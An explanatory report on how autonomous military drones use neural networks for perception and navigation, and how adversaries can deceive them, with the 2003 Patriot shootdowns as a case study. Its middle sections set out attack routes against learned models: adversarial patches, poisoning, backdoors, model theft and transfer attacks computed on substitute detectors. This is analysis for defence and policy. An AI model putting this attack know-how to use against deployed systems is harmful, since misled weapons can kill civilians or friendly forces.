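# Autonomous military systems and the manipulation of learned perception and estimation

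## How autonomous military systems perceive, estimate and can be deceived

Autonomous military systems are drones, ground vehicles and munitions that perform part of their task without a person steering them. Many now rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand. *Learned perception* is the use of such networks to turn sensor data into detections, classes and tracks of objects. A vehicle must also work out its own position, speed and heading, and often those of its target, from measurements that always contain some error, a task called *state estimation*. Engineers have long done this with conventional mathematics and often still do. In a *learned estimator*, a trained network supplies the measurements, their uncertainty or the rule for updating the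 estimate.

*Adversarial manipulation* is any deliberate change to the scene, the signal, the training data or the model that causes a learned component to make mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea from theoretical work in 1988 to spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004. It dates the first effective method against neural networks to 2013.

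### One attack drone, from launch to impact

The first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge, is one of the most common weapons in Ukraine. A pilot steers it by live video from its camera and crashes it into the target. Kateryna Bondar describes such flights in detail in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with manufacturers, so some of its information about performance comes from companies with products to sell.

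The pilot launches the drone and flies it by hand towards the front. On the way, the enemy may *jam* the radio link or the satellite positioning by drowning the real signal in noise, or *spoof* the positioning by transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as real. The simplest countermeasure is a cruise control that uses no learning. The one in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area.

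More capable drones navigate by camera. In visual odometry, software measures how features on the ground shift from one frame to the next and computes the drone's motion from that. Small errors add up over distance, so it helps to compare the camera picture occasionally with satellite and terrain images stored on board. Conventional software can do this too. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles matched camera images to stored scenes in the 1980s. CSIS reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones now use trained models to recognise terrain. The American manufacturer Skydio, by contrast, used improved geometric methods and a large stock of its own data to raise the ceiling for navigation without satellite signals from 30 to 300 metres.

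State estimation combines these measurements. It usually relies on a filter, a set of equations that weights each new measurement by its expected error, or on an optimiser that does much the same over a longer stretch of flight. Hivemind, software from the American firm Shield AI, uses an optimiser to combine data from cameras, satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Combining data from several sensors into a single result is called *sensor fusion*. Whether any part of such an estimator is learned depends on the product, and one labelled "AI navigation" may have an estimator with no learned parts.

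On many FPV drones, the pilot finds a vehicle near the target area by watching the video. Drones with automatic target recognition run a detector, a trained network that draws a box around each object and gives it a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* names YOLOv8, a free, downloadable detector, among the software in use. CSIS puts recognition range at about 1 km on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 km in the best conditions. The labels are coarse, though. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras can tell a tank from a human, but that nobody has worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

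The pilot then flips a switch and the onboard computer takes over. With a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a red square closes around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Simpler trackers have no neural network. They follow a group of pixels, much as a camera's autofocus does, and can lose the target when a truck drives into shadow or behind trees. RBC-Ukraine lists separate modes on the Fourth Law module for manual tracking, AI targeting and enhanced neural-network targeting of armoured targets, so how much the module depends on learned perception can vary with its setting.

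*Terminal guidance* is the steering of a munition over the last stretch to its target. Much of it is conventional control software acting on the tracker's output. The pilot can still adjust the aim towards a weak point while the link holds, but nobody can intervene once it fails. Publicity sometimes exaggerates how automated the guidance is. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s* judged that the claims about two early Ukrainian videos of "automated" attacks were overblown, and that an autopilot had kept the drones on course after the link degraded or broke, possibly with some automatic guidance as well.

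CSIS's interviewees agreed that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Agreement among users and makers is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, and Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

### Autonomy as a matter of functions

A drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. It can fly itself and leave the choice of target to the pilot, or find targets itself and wait for permission to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes machine learning in the war in Ukraine as limited to narrow tasks, such as homing and target lock, while an operator identifies the target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes a similar arrangement on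 the Russian side, where the operator still determines the target and the drone then pursues it.

A strike that a human authorises can still depend on learned perception. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a report of June 2026, a spokesperson for the Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative Brave1 says that a human always authorises drone strikes. The same report describes the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. Its operator reportedly picks an object, which AI may already have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. The operator can miss a perception error at two stages. Before the lock, the detector may overlook a truck, and the operator may then never look at it. After the lock, the tracker may switch to another object when the operator has already made the last human decision. Many such systems fall outside formal definitions of autonomous weapons, which US policy defines as weapons that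 select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The gap between decision and impact can be long. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) says an operator guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target, even without contact with the operator. He still expects operators to remain, because a system error on a 200 km flight could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

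### How a detector is trained, and why it fails

A developer starts with a large collection of images in which people have marked and labelled the objects of interest. The network f has adjustable numbers θ. For an image x with correct answer y, the loss L(f_θ(x), y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training changes θ in small steps until the average loss across the collection is low. The developer then tests the network on images held back from training.

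The drone carries the detector's learned parameters, θ, which encode whichever colours, textures, gradients and shapes happened to separate the labels in the training images. Experts explaining this to the press often use the shorthand of a database in the drone, with which it compares the camera picture, but a trained detector of this kind stores no pictures.

Low average loss does not guarantee that a detector will correctly interpret an image unlike any in its training collection. Engineers call such an image *out of distribution*. Snow, a new camera or an unusual coat of paint can produce one. Making the detector more tolerant of such changes risks false detections. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses.

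An attacker can deliberately exploit the same function by computing special inputs. He leaves θ alone and changes the image from x to x + δ, choosing δ to raise the loss while keeping δ within some limit. With full access to the network, he can calculate which change to each pixel raises the loss fastest. The result may look meaningless to a person. One explanation from Vassilev and colleagues is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but do not match human perception.

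Digital experiments usually keep δ too faint to notice. On a real object the change can be visible, but it must fit on a physical surface and keep working as distance, angle and light vary. Detectors are also harder to fool than networks that give one label to a whole picture, because the attack must succeed across many candidate boxes of different sizes.

A *false negative* is a real target missed, and a *false positive* is a non-target reported as a target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, gives a military example of each, in which software mistakes an explosive device for a rock or a friendly combat vehicle for an enemy one. Raising the confidence score that a detection must reach reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Instead of reporting the two errors separately, researchers often report *mean average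 precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 percent for how well a detector locates and labels objects across the range of confidence thresholds. For a weapon, it matters a great deal whether an attack hides real targets or creates false ones, but a fall in mAP does not by itself show which happened.

Errors in perception can also spread to the rest of the system. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) notes that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, and that sensor fusion can amplify a false reading. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack that alters only scattered video frames but still causes long-lasting tracking failures.

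### Where manipulation enters

| Point of entry | Form | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Adversarial patch | A surface in the camera's view, plus the target model or a similar one to compute the pattern against |
| Scene | Out-of-distribution disguise, decoy | A surface or object in view; no access to any model |
| Signal | Spoofing | A transmitter that reaches the sensor and knowledge of the signal's format; no access to the model |
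| Training data | Poisoning | The ability to insert or alter training examples, in some variants their labels too |
| Model | Hidden trigger (backdoor) | Control of the training data, code or parameters, and later a way to put the trigger before the sensor |
| Model | Theft | Repeated queries to the model, or a captured copy |

Protecting a system against one form of deception can make it more vulnerable to another. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call industry practice against satellite spoofing relatively mature. A drone that navigates by camera instead of satellite signals avoids that attack entirely, but its position estimate then depends on the scene below.

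According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, which can include images from social media, and retrain them often. Someone could in principle poison such a dataset by staging or posting images that end up in it. This is an inference from how the firms gather data, not a reported incident.

A backdoor, or hidden trigger, requires more of the attacker, who must train the network to behave normally until a chosen pattern appears in front of the sensor. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. A supplier who can alter the model's parameters may plant one directly, which matters to any force that builds on free pre-trained models. Stealing a model causes no error by itself, but it gives the attacker the knowledge to compute better attacks. This is a second reason, besides guarding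 a technical lead, to encrypt onboard software as Ukrainian developers do.

The other main difference between attacks is how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker prepares with full knowledge of the target model. A *black-box attack* is prepared without access to the model's internals, though in NIST's usage the attacker may still submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An army can hardly query an enemy drone in flight, so it is more likely to train a substitute network, compute the attack on that, and transfer it to the drone. This can work because separately trained networks tend to make similar mistakes. Public detectors such as YOLOv8 are widely used, which makes a close substitute easier to build. But the manufacturer's retraining changes the parameters, and only experiments can show how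 well a transferred attack still works.

*SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, notes that tests of poisoning, patches and model theft typically take place in simulation or under far more control than a battlefield would allow, and calls the operational risks largely unknown. The programme aims to build a *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

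### Patches, disguises and ordinary camouflage

Public reports tend to call all of these camouflage. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* (June 2026) uses the word for paint meant to fool algorithms, but notes that the vehicles are painted to stand out. Ordinary camouflage instead makes an object hard for both people and networks to separate from its background.

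An *out-of-distribution disguise* gives a vehicle an appearance unlike the training images. It may cause errors, but it is not computed against a model, and a person may recognise the vehicle at once. An *adversarial patch* is a physical pattern computed to make a particular kind of network misread a scene. A *decoy* is an object or signal, such as an inflatable tank, meant to pass for a real target. Decoys are used to cause false positives, while disguises and patches are usually used to cause false negatives.

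A defender's options depend on whether a deception confuses the network or hides detail from the sensor. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that a disguise like the stripes on Russian trucks would not work for long, because developers retrain the network on thousands of images of the new paint, the other side changes the paint, and the cycle begins again. Retraining also helps against patches if developers add computed examples with the correct labels, though this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It helps less against good camouflage, since training cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. A thermal sensor might capture what the camera missed. Decoys fall somewhere between these cases. CSIS lists them among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but elsewhere credits the same software with countering them. Both statements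 can hold only as long as retraining keeps pace with new decoys.

Civilian experience suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. If armies do the same, disguises and decoys will be more common than optimised patches. Improvised and computed patterns may look much the same, so a photograph of a strangely painted truck cannot show which kind it has without information about how the pattern was made.

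## Why a deceived sensor matters more in military use

The argument that a deceived sensor does more harm in war than in civilian life is largely theoretical. It has five premises: the opponent is capable and adapts, jamming cuts off the human who might notice the deception, errors kill people, many units share one model, and a strike that nobody can explain may escalate a crisis. Scharre (2016) developed much of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper is about weapons that choose their own targets, which, he wrote at the time, "generally do not exist". His argument applies less well to drones whose operator picks the target.

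### An opponent with time to prepare

For Scharre, the crucial difference between military systems and other complex machinery, such as nuclear power plants, is that a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. Elie Alhajjar applies this point to machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, an article for AFCEA, a US association of military communications specialists. Patterns that fool a network seldom occur by chance, so a civilian system may rarely encounter one. But armies most want to send robots where soldiers would be in the greatest danger, and the enemy has the most control there over what appears in front of a camera.

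Armies used dummy guns long before machine learning, but learned perception gives them a chance to test a deception on a copy of the system they want to fool. To fool a pilot, an army has to guess how the pilot will interpret a scene. If it captures a drone and can run the software, it can try one disguise after another, and every other drone with the same software will respond in the same way to the same image. Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". The advantage lasts only until the other side changes the software, and it shrinks if light, distance and angle in the field differ from those in the tests.

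### What an operator could have stopped

Scharre measures a weapon's danger by the damage it can do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. He compares two weapons that home in on radar transmissions. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. Harpy, a *loitering munition* (one that circles while it looks for a target), searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both weapons home in on friendly radars, Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles could hit more than one friendly radar.

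Jamming lengthens that interval because it cuts the link an operator would use to step in. Wilson and Donnelly note in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* that on Ukrainian attack drones, the operator marks the target before the software takes over. Jamming these drones removes only the operator's chance to break off the attack, and each drone can make only one wrong attack because it carries one charge. The premise applies in full to drones that search for targets after losing contact.

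It also assumes that the operator would have noticed something. Alhajjar thinks people working alongside AI can recognise an attack and guide the system back to proper behaviour. That is plausible for a garish disguise in a clear video, but less so for a good decoy. In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article for The Forge, an Australian Defence Department website, Shaza Arif also favours human involvement, but warns that the delay it causes can deprive commanders of the speed they wanted from the software.

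### One model in many drones

Suppose ten drones attack a disguised vehicle, and each has a 0.2 probability of failing to recognise it. If the drones fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all carry the same model, and the disguise has a 0.2 chance of defeating that model, all ten fail together about one time in five.

On average, two drones in ten fail in both cases, but the spread is very different. If failures are independent, at least five drones recognise the vehicle in more than 99 percent of attacks, and a commander can plan on that. If the failure is shared, either all ten recognise it or none do. The enemy also learns more from fooling a shared model, because the same disguise will probably work again. A disguise that fooled one independent drone still has only a 0.2 chance of fooling the next.

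Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Ten copies of a model approach from different distances and angles, so even a good disguise may not fool them all. If 20 percent of disguises succeed, and a successful one fools each copy independently with probability 0.9, all ten fail in about 7 percent of attacks (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰). If copies of the same model always fail together, putting a second, separately trained model in half the drones would cut the chance that all ten fail from 20 percent to 4 percent. It would also raise the chance that at least half fail from 20 to 36 percent. These figures assume that the two models fail independently, which is doubtful, since an attack computed on one model can also fool another. Arif recommends using different kinds of sensor, so that a trick against one does not disable the whole system.

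Scharre contrasts this with human diversity. One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. He feared mass fratricide, in which a whole fleet of weapons attacks its own side. A disguise that hides trucks makes an attack fail, and the attacker loses drones and perhaps the battle, but it does not in itself send weapons towards the attacker's own side or bystanders. A shared fault makes weapons attack the wrong people only if it produces false positives.

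Sharing a model also makes repairs easier. One corrected file can fix the whole fleet, whereas an army would have to retrain its pilots one by one. Experiments are needed to show how well a retrained model resists the next trick, but the repair can't start until someone notices the fault. If a drone's link is jammed when it flies past a disguised truck, it sends back no video, and its operator may well blame the jamming for the miss.

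### How hiding soldiers can endanger civilians

False positives can rise even when the enemy only wants to hide. In an illustrative area with 1,000 vehicles, 50 are military. A detector that finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 950 civilian ones makes 45 correct detections and 19 wrong ones.

The soldiers then disguise their vehicles, and the detection rate halves to 45 percent. The operator lowers the confidence threshold to restore the detection rate, but this raises the false-positive rate to 6 percent and the number of false positives to 57.

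| Illustrative case | Correct detections (of 50 military vehicles) | Wrong detections (of 950 civilian vehicles) | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 22–23 | 19 | 46% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 45 | 57 | 56% |

By the end, the disguise gives the soldiers no protection, because the detector finds as many of their vehicles as before. Wrong detections have tripled, and all of them are civilian vehicles. This can happen without either side intending it, whatever duties the law of armed conflict places on each.

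A wrong detection does not always lead to a strike. If a person checks every detection and rejects nine in ten of the mistakes, about two civilian vehicles remain in danger before the disguise and about six after it. If jamming or haste prevents the check, all 57 vehicles wrongly detected after the disguise remain in danger. These figures also depend heavily on the assumed 6 percent. A detector that could still distinguish disguised military vehicles well from civilian ones would need a smaller change in its threshold and would make fewer extra errors.

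The operator could instead leave the threshold alone and miss 27 or 28 military vehicles. Missing a target is often the less harmful error for people nearby, and a commander hunting supply trucks in a town might accept it. An air-defence crew faces a greater risk, because the object it ignores may be a missile aimed at the crew or the troops it protects.

When targets are rarer, a larger share of detections are wrong. With 5 military vehicles among the 1,000 instead of 50, the original detector would make four or five correct detections and about 20 wrong ones, even with no vehicles disguised.

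### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Weapons that can fire without a human deciding on each shot have been in service for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several, including Patriot, a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them and helps direct missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

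Patriot's computer applied criteria that people had programmed, not criteria learned from data, and the inquiries describe no attempt to deceive it. The shootdowns are therefore not direct evidence of how neural networks fail, but they are a well-documented case of automated misclassification in combat.

Targets were far rarer than in the example of the 1,000 vehicles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew some 41,000 flights. Two mistaken engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports the 18 percent figure. It is by John Hawley, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the Army's study of the human side of the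 shootdowns.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. Such broad criteria have much the same effect as a low detection threshold.

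The battery also queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly. It got no answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

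*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Defense.gov story on the US Central Command (CENTCOM) investigation, attributes the misidentification to the transponder's failure and says that the crew followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew followed the rules but considered them too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

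CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from a US research organisation, raises a general objection to the argument for higher stakes. It holds that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process within which armed forces use them, and it judges the real risk to be low. Several of the other factors in 2003 were gaps in that process. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery lacked one set of identification codes. The Tornado's return route did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

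The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was flying near Karbala on 2 April. According to CENTCOM's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and alerted a command centre, which also identified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This complicates Scharre's point about human diversity, because people in three places made the same error and treated their agreement as confirmation.

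Drones that share a model could mislead their operators in the same way. Two independent detectors that each wrongly flag 2 percent of civilian vehicles would both flag about 1 in 2,500. Two copies of one detector, looking from the same angle, would both flag up to 1 in 50.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account of the F/A-18 shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to review any launch first, so batteries kept the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but because the computer was still in automatic mode, the system fired. Public accounts do not establish which version is right, and the Defense Science Board warned that the available data often could not establish exact causes.

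The history of Patriot also gives reason to doubt that updates will solve the problem. Hawley found in 2007 that operational tests before the war had already exposed classification errors, but software upgrades did not fully correct them and crew training did not cover them. A neural network may be quicker to change, but the organisation using it still has to act on test results.

Human operators are fooled too, sometimes when little automation is involved. Scharre recounts that the day after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and shot it down. Air University's *US Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr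 Az Zawr Investigation* attributes a mistaken coalition air strike in Syria mainly to human factors in the targeting process. These cases do not compare the error rates of people and software at the same task, so they cannot show which is safer, but they make it hard to assume that an operator with a working link would have noticed the deception.

Scharre argues that a person can be useful without always being right. Patriot crews made mistakes, but they could stop the system once they saw that something was wrong. In his view, a fully autonomous version might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. That claim is counterfactual, but the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control over Patriot.

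### Escalation through false detections

Both Patriot shootdowns involved allies and were followed by investigations rather than reprisals. The same was true in March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during fighting with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released the next day, notes that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and thanks its forces for their help. It attributes the loss to air defences, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to Kuwaiti fighter jets. The two governments could recognise the attack as a mistake without agreeing on its cause.

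Deceived sensors would give rivals in a crisis less reason to believe each other. Scharre gives the example of a reusable armed drone patrolling a disputed area before any fighting has begun. A state might send one because it risks no pilot and can defend itself if the enemy jams its communications link. If the drone then attacks, its software has in effect started hostilities. Scharre's drone correctly identifies an enemy target that nobody wanted to attack yet, but a false detection could have the same result. The state under attack would see only the strike, and could not tell whether it was ordered or resulted from a fault or deception.

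CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a Georgetown University study, similarly warns of inadvertent escalation if forces adopt AI systems before they understand how those systems fail. Arif extends the concern to deterrence, which depends on each side's estimate of the other's strength and intentions. An enemy that corrupts the data behind those estimates could provoke a decision that neither side wanted.

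The best historical evidence comes from a warning system rather than a weapon. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, and an automated system reported it as five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Scharre uses the episode to show what a person's knowledge of the wider situation can add. However, it is a single case, and nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have believed the alarm if he had passed it on.

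Scharre's other example comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index, lost nearly 10 percent in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Researchers and government bodies still disputed the causes years later, and one trader faced charges of manipulating the market. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but in war no outside authority can pause the fighting while the two sides work out what happened.

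Arif suggests that hostile states might agree to tell each other promptly when a system behaves abnormally. The state receiving such a message might have little reason to believe it, a problem Scharre identifies in the 1983 case. The Soviet Union could have used its hotline to ask Washington whether the missiles were real, but an American denial would have meant little, since the United States would have denied a real attack as well.

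## What is publicly known about which systems depend on learned perception

These dangers apply to a weapon to different degrees depending on what its trained networks do. A drone that uses a network only to outline a truck its pilot has already chosen can go wrong in fewer ways than a drone that searches a road by itself. Armed forces and manufacturers seldom publish enough for an outsider to tell which kind a drone is, and much of what they publish is advertising.

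### What different sources can establish

An agency that pays for software can inspect it, so official programme documents are the best evidence that a learned component exists and what it does. In January 2026 DARPA announced the end of RACER, a programme to make ground vehicles drive themselves across rough country without satellite positioning. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*, the programme produced algorithms, datasets and neural-network models for several kinds of vehicle, including perception software that predicts the terrain ahead. Few weapons makers describe their software this explicitly. However, DARPA was announcing its own success, and the article gives no error rates.

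Examination of captured hardware ranks next. It does not depend on the maker's honesty, and it shows what a drone could run, though not necessarily what it did run. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Russian intelligence report on a damaged Bumblebee, an attack quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The examiners thought its chips matched the world's best. Neural networks benefit from fast chips, but conventional navigation software can run on them too. The examiner's interests also matter. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has less at stake than either army. It has examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia is adopting AI as well. The software itself would be better evidence than any official announcement, but developers encrypt it to keep examiners from reading it.

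Interviews by research institutes can cover functions that leave no trace in the hardware, and an institute can compare answers from several people. But the interviewees decide what to reveal, and some institutes are arguing for a policy. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Matt Mande, says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later, where it urges the United States to start experimenting, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It gives no technical evidence about the V2U that would show which description is right.

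Journalists can sometimes watch a system work. The Times reporter visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months, and saw a test of Underdog, a terminal-guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. For half an hour, an unarmed drone chased a car and closed in on it whatever the driver did. According to the article, the conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds and a single vehicle to follow. Even in a harder test, a spectator could not have seen whether the drone used a neural network or a simpler tracker.

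Other journalism only repeats claims from its sources. In August 2026, Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* reported that Russian drones with AI can find vehicles under trees. Its source was a Telegram channel commenting on footage of one destroyed vehicle. The footage cannot show how many other vehicles the drone missed.

Manufacturers' claims rank last because outsiders can rarely check them, even though manufacturers know most about their products. Frontliner's *Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* notes that Russia's 2023 claim to have added AI to the Lancet-3 attack drone had no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. Such claims do not become more reliable when a better source repeats them. The Times' figure of more than 1,000 combat flights for the Bumblebee comes from the manufacturer's pamphlet,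 and much of what CSIS knows about Ukrainian guidance modules comes from the firms that make them.

### Eight systems

The Hornet is among the most discussed of these systems but one of the least documented. Its maker would not comment when France 24 journalists asked how it steers, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an English version of their article published by Modern Ghana. The best source identified by name on its functions is an outside analyst. No source gives an error rate for the Hornet or any of the other seven systems below.

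| System | Reported learned function | Who reports it | Model and training data | If perception fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, US software for ground vehicles | Predicting terrain | DARPA, in Defence Blog | Neural networks of undisclosed type; adapts to new terrain in about a day | Undisclosed |
| Hornet, US-made attack drone used by Ukraine | Recognising vehicles; final approach | George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, in Modern Ghana | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
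| ZIR, Ukrainian guidance kit | Detecting and labelling vehicles and people | The company, in CSIS | Unnamed pretrained model; open-source data | Undisclosed |
| The Fourth Law's module, Ukrainian | Redrawing the outline of a locked target | The company, in CSIS | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Underdog, Ukrainian module | Following a locked target | The company, in The New York Times | "Extensively trained software" of undisclosed type | Pilot can take over while the link holds |
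| Ukrainian long-range drones | Recognising terrain and targets | An unnamed industry representative, in CSIS | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tyuvik, Russian light attack drone | Homing on a target chosen by the operator; possibly not learned | Its developers, in Institute for the Study of War | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| V2U, Russian drone | All or most of a mission | CSIS | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

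The Tyuvik entry is doubtful because the Institute for the Study of War groups it with drones that have "machine vision", a term that covers trackers with and without a neural network. The entry for long-range drones groups together models that differ from one another. One of them, the Lyutyi, reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steers it on the final approach. Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how that person stays in contact with the drone.

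Developers sometimes describe what happens when a system other than perception fails. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, one developer explains that his drone can recognise features such as crossroads when it gets lost, and can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains satellite positioning. This explanation covers the loss of a satellite signal, but not a recognition error, such as mistaking one crossroads for another, which the drone may not detect.

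### The CSIS study of Ukraine

Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS is one of the most detailed public accounts of AI in Ukrainian drones. Its 11 case studies, most of which cover one product each, draw on her interviews. It contains no flight records and no count of the missions behind its success rates.

Besides the rise in successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, the study reports that autonomous navigation often cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The second finding probably follows from the first. If each drone succeeds with probability p and one success is enough, a unit needs 1/p drones per target on average, which is about eight for p = 0.12 and 1.3 for p = 0.75. Any error in the success rates would therefore carry over to the reported saving in drones.

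The comparison also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that highly skilled operators succeed in 30 to 50 percent. For those skilled operators, a rise to 70 to 80 percent would multiply the success rate by 1.4 to 2.7 and save only a drone or two per target. A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. They may have been referring to other products, or to flights without jamming, where a good pilot keeps the video link to the end.

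The success rates do not isolate the effect of learned perception, and this gap matters more to an enemy who wants to deceive these drones. "Autonomous navigation" in the study includes both VGI-9's cruise control, which has no learned parts, and networks that recognise terrain and targets. If recognition accounts for most of the improvement, a good disguise could undo much of it, but if cruise control does, fooling the networks would lower Ukraine's success rate only slightly.

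AI-enhanced drones were also rare at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year. The number has grown since, and NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025.

The study does give one error rate, a 1.6 percent false-positive rate for Zvook, a network of microphones whose software uses machine learning to detect drones and missiles by their sound. The study does not specify whether that is a share of all alarms or of all harmless sounds, and it gives no rate for missed missiles. Still, the figure shows that developers can measure such errors and sometimes publish them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence uses a separate set of test images, including tanks under camouflage and nets, to assess false positives in its drone-footage detectors. The ministry presumably knows how well those detectors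 cope with ordinary concealment, but CSIS reports no results.

### What open-source models tell an attacker

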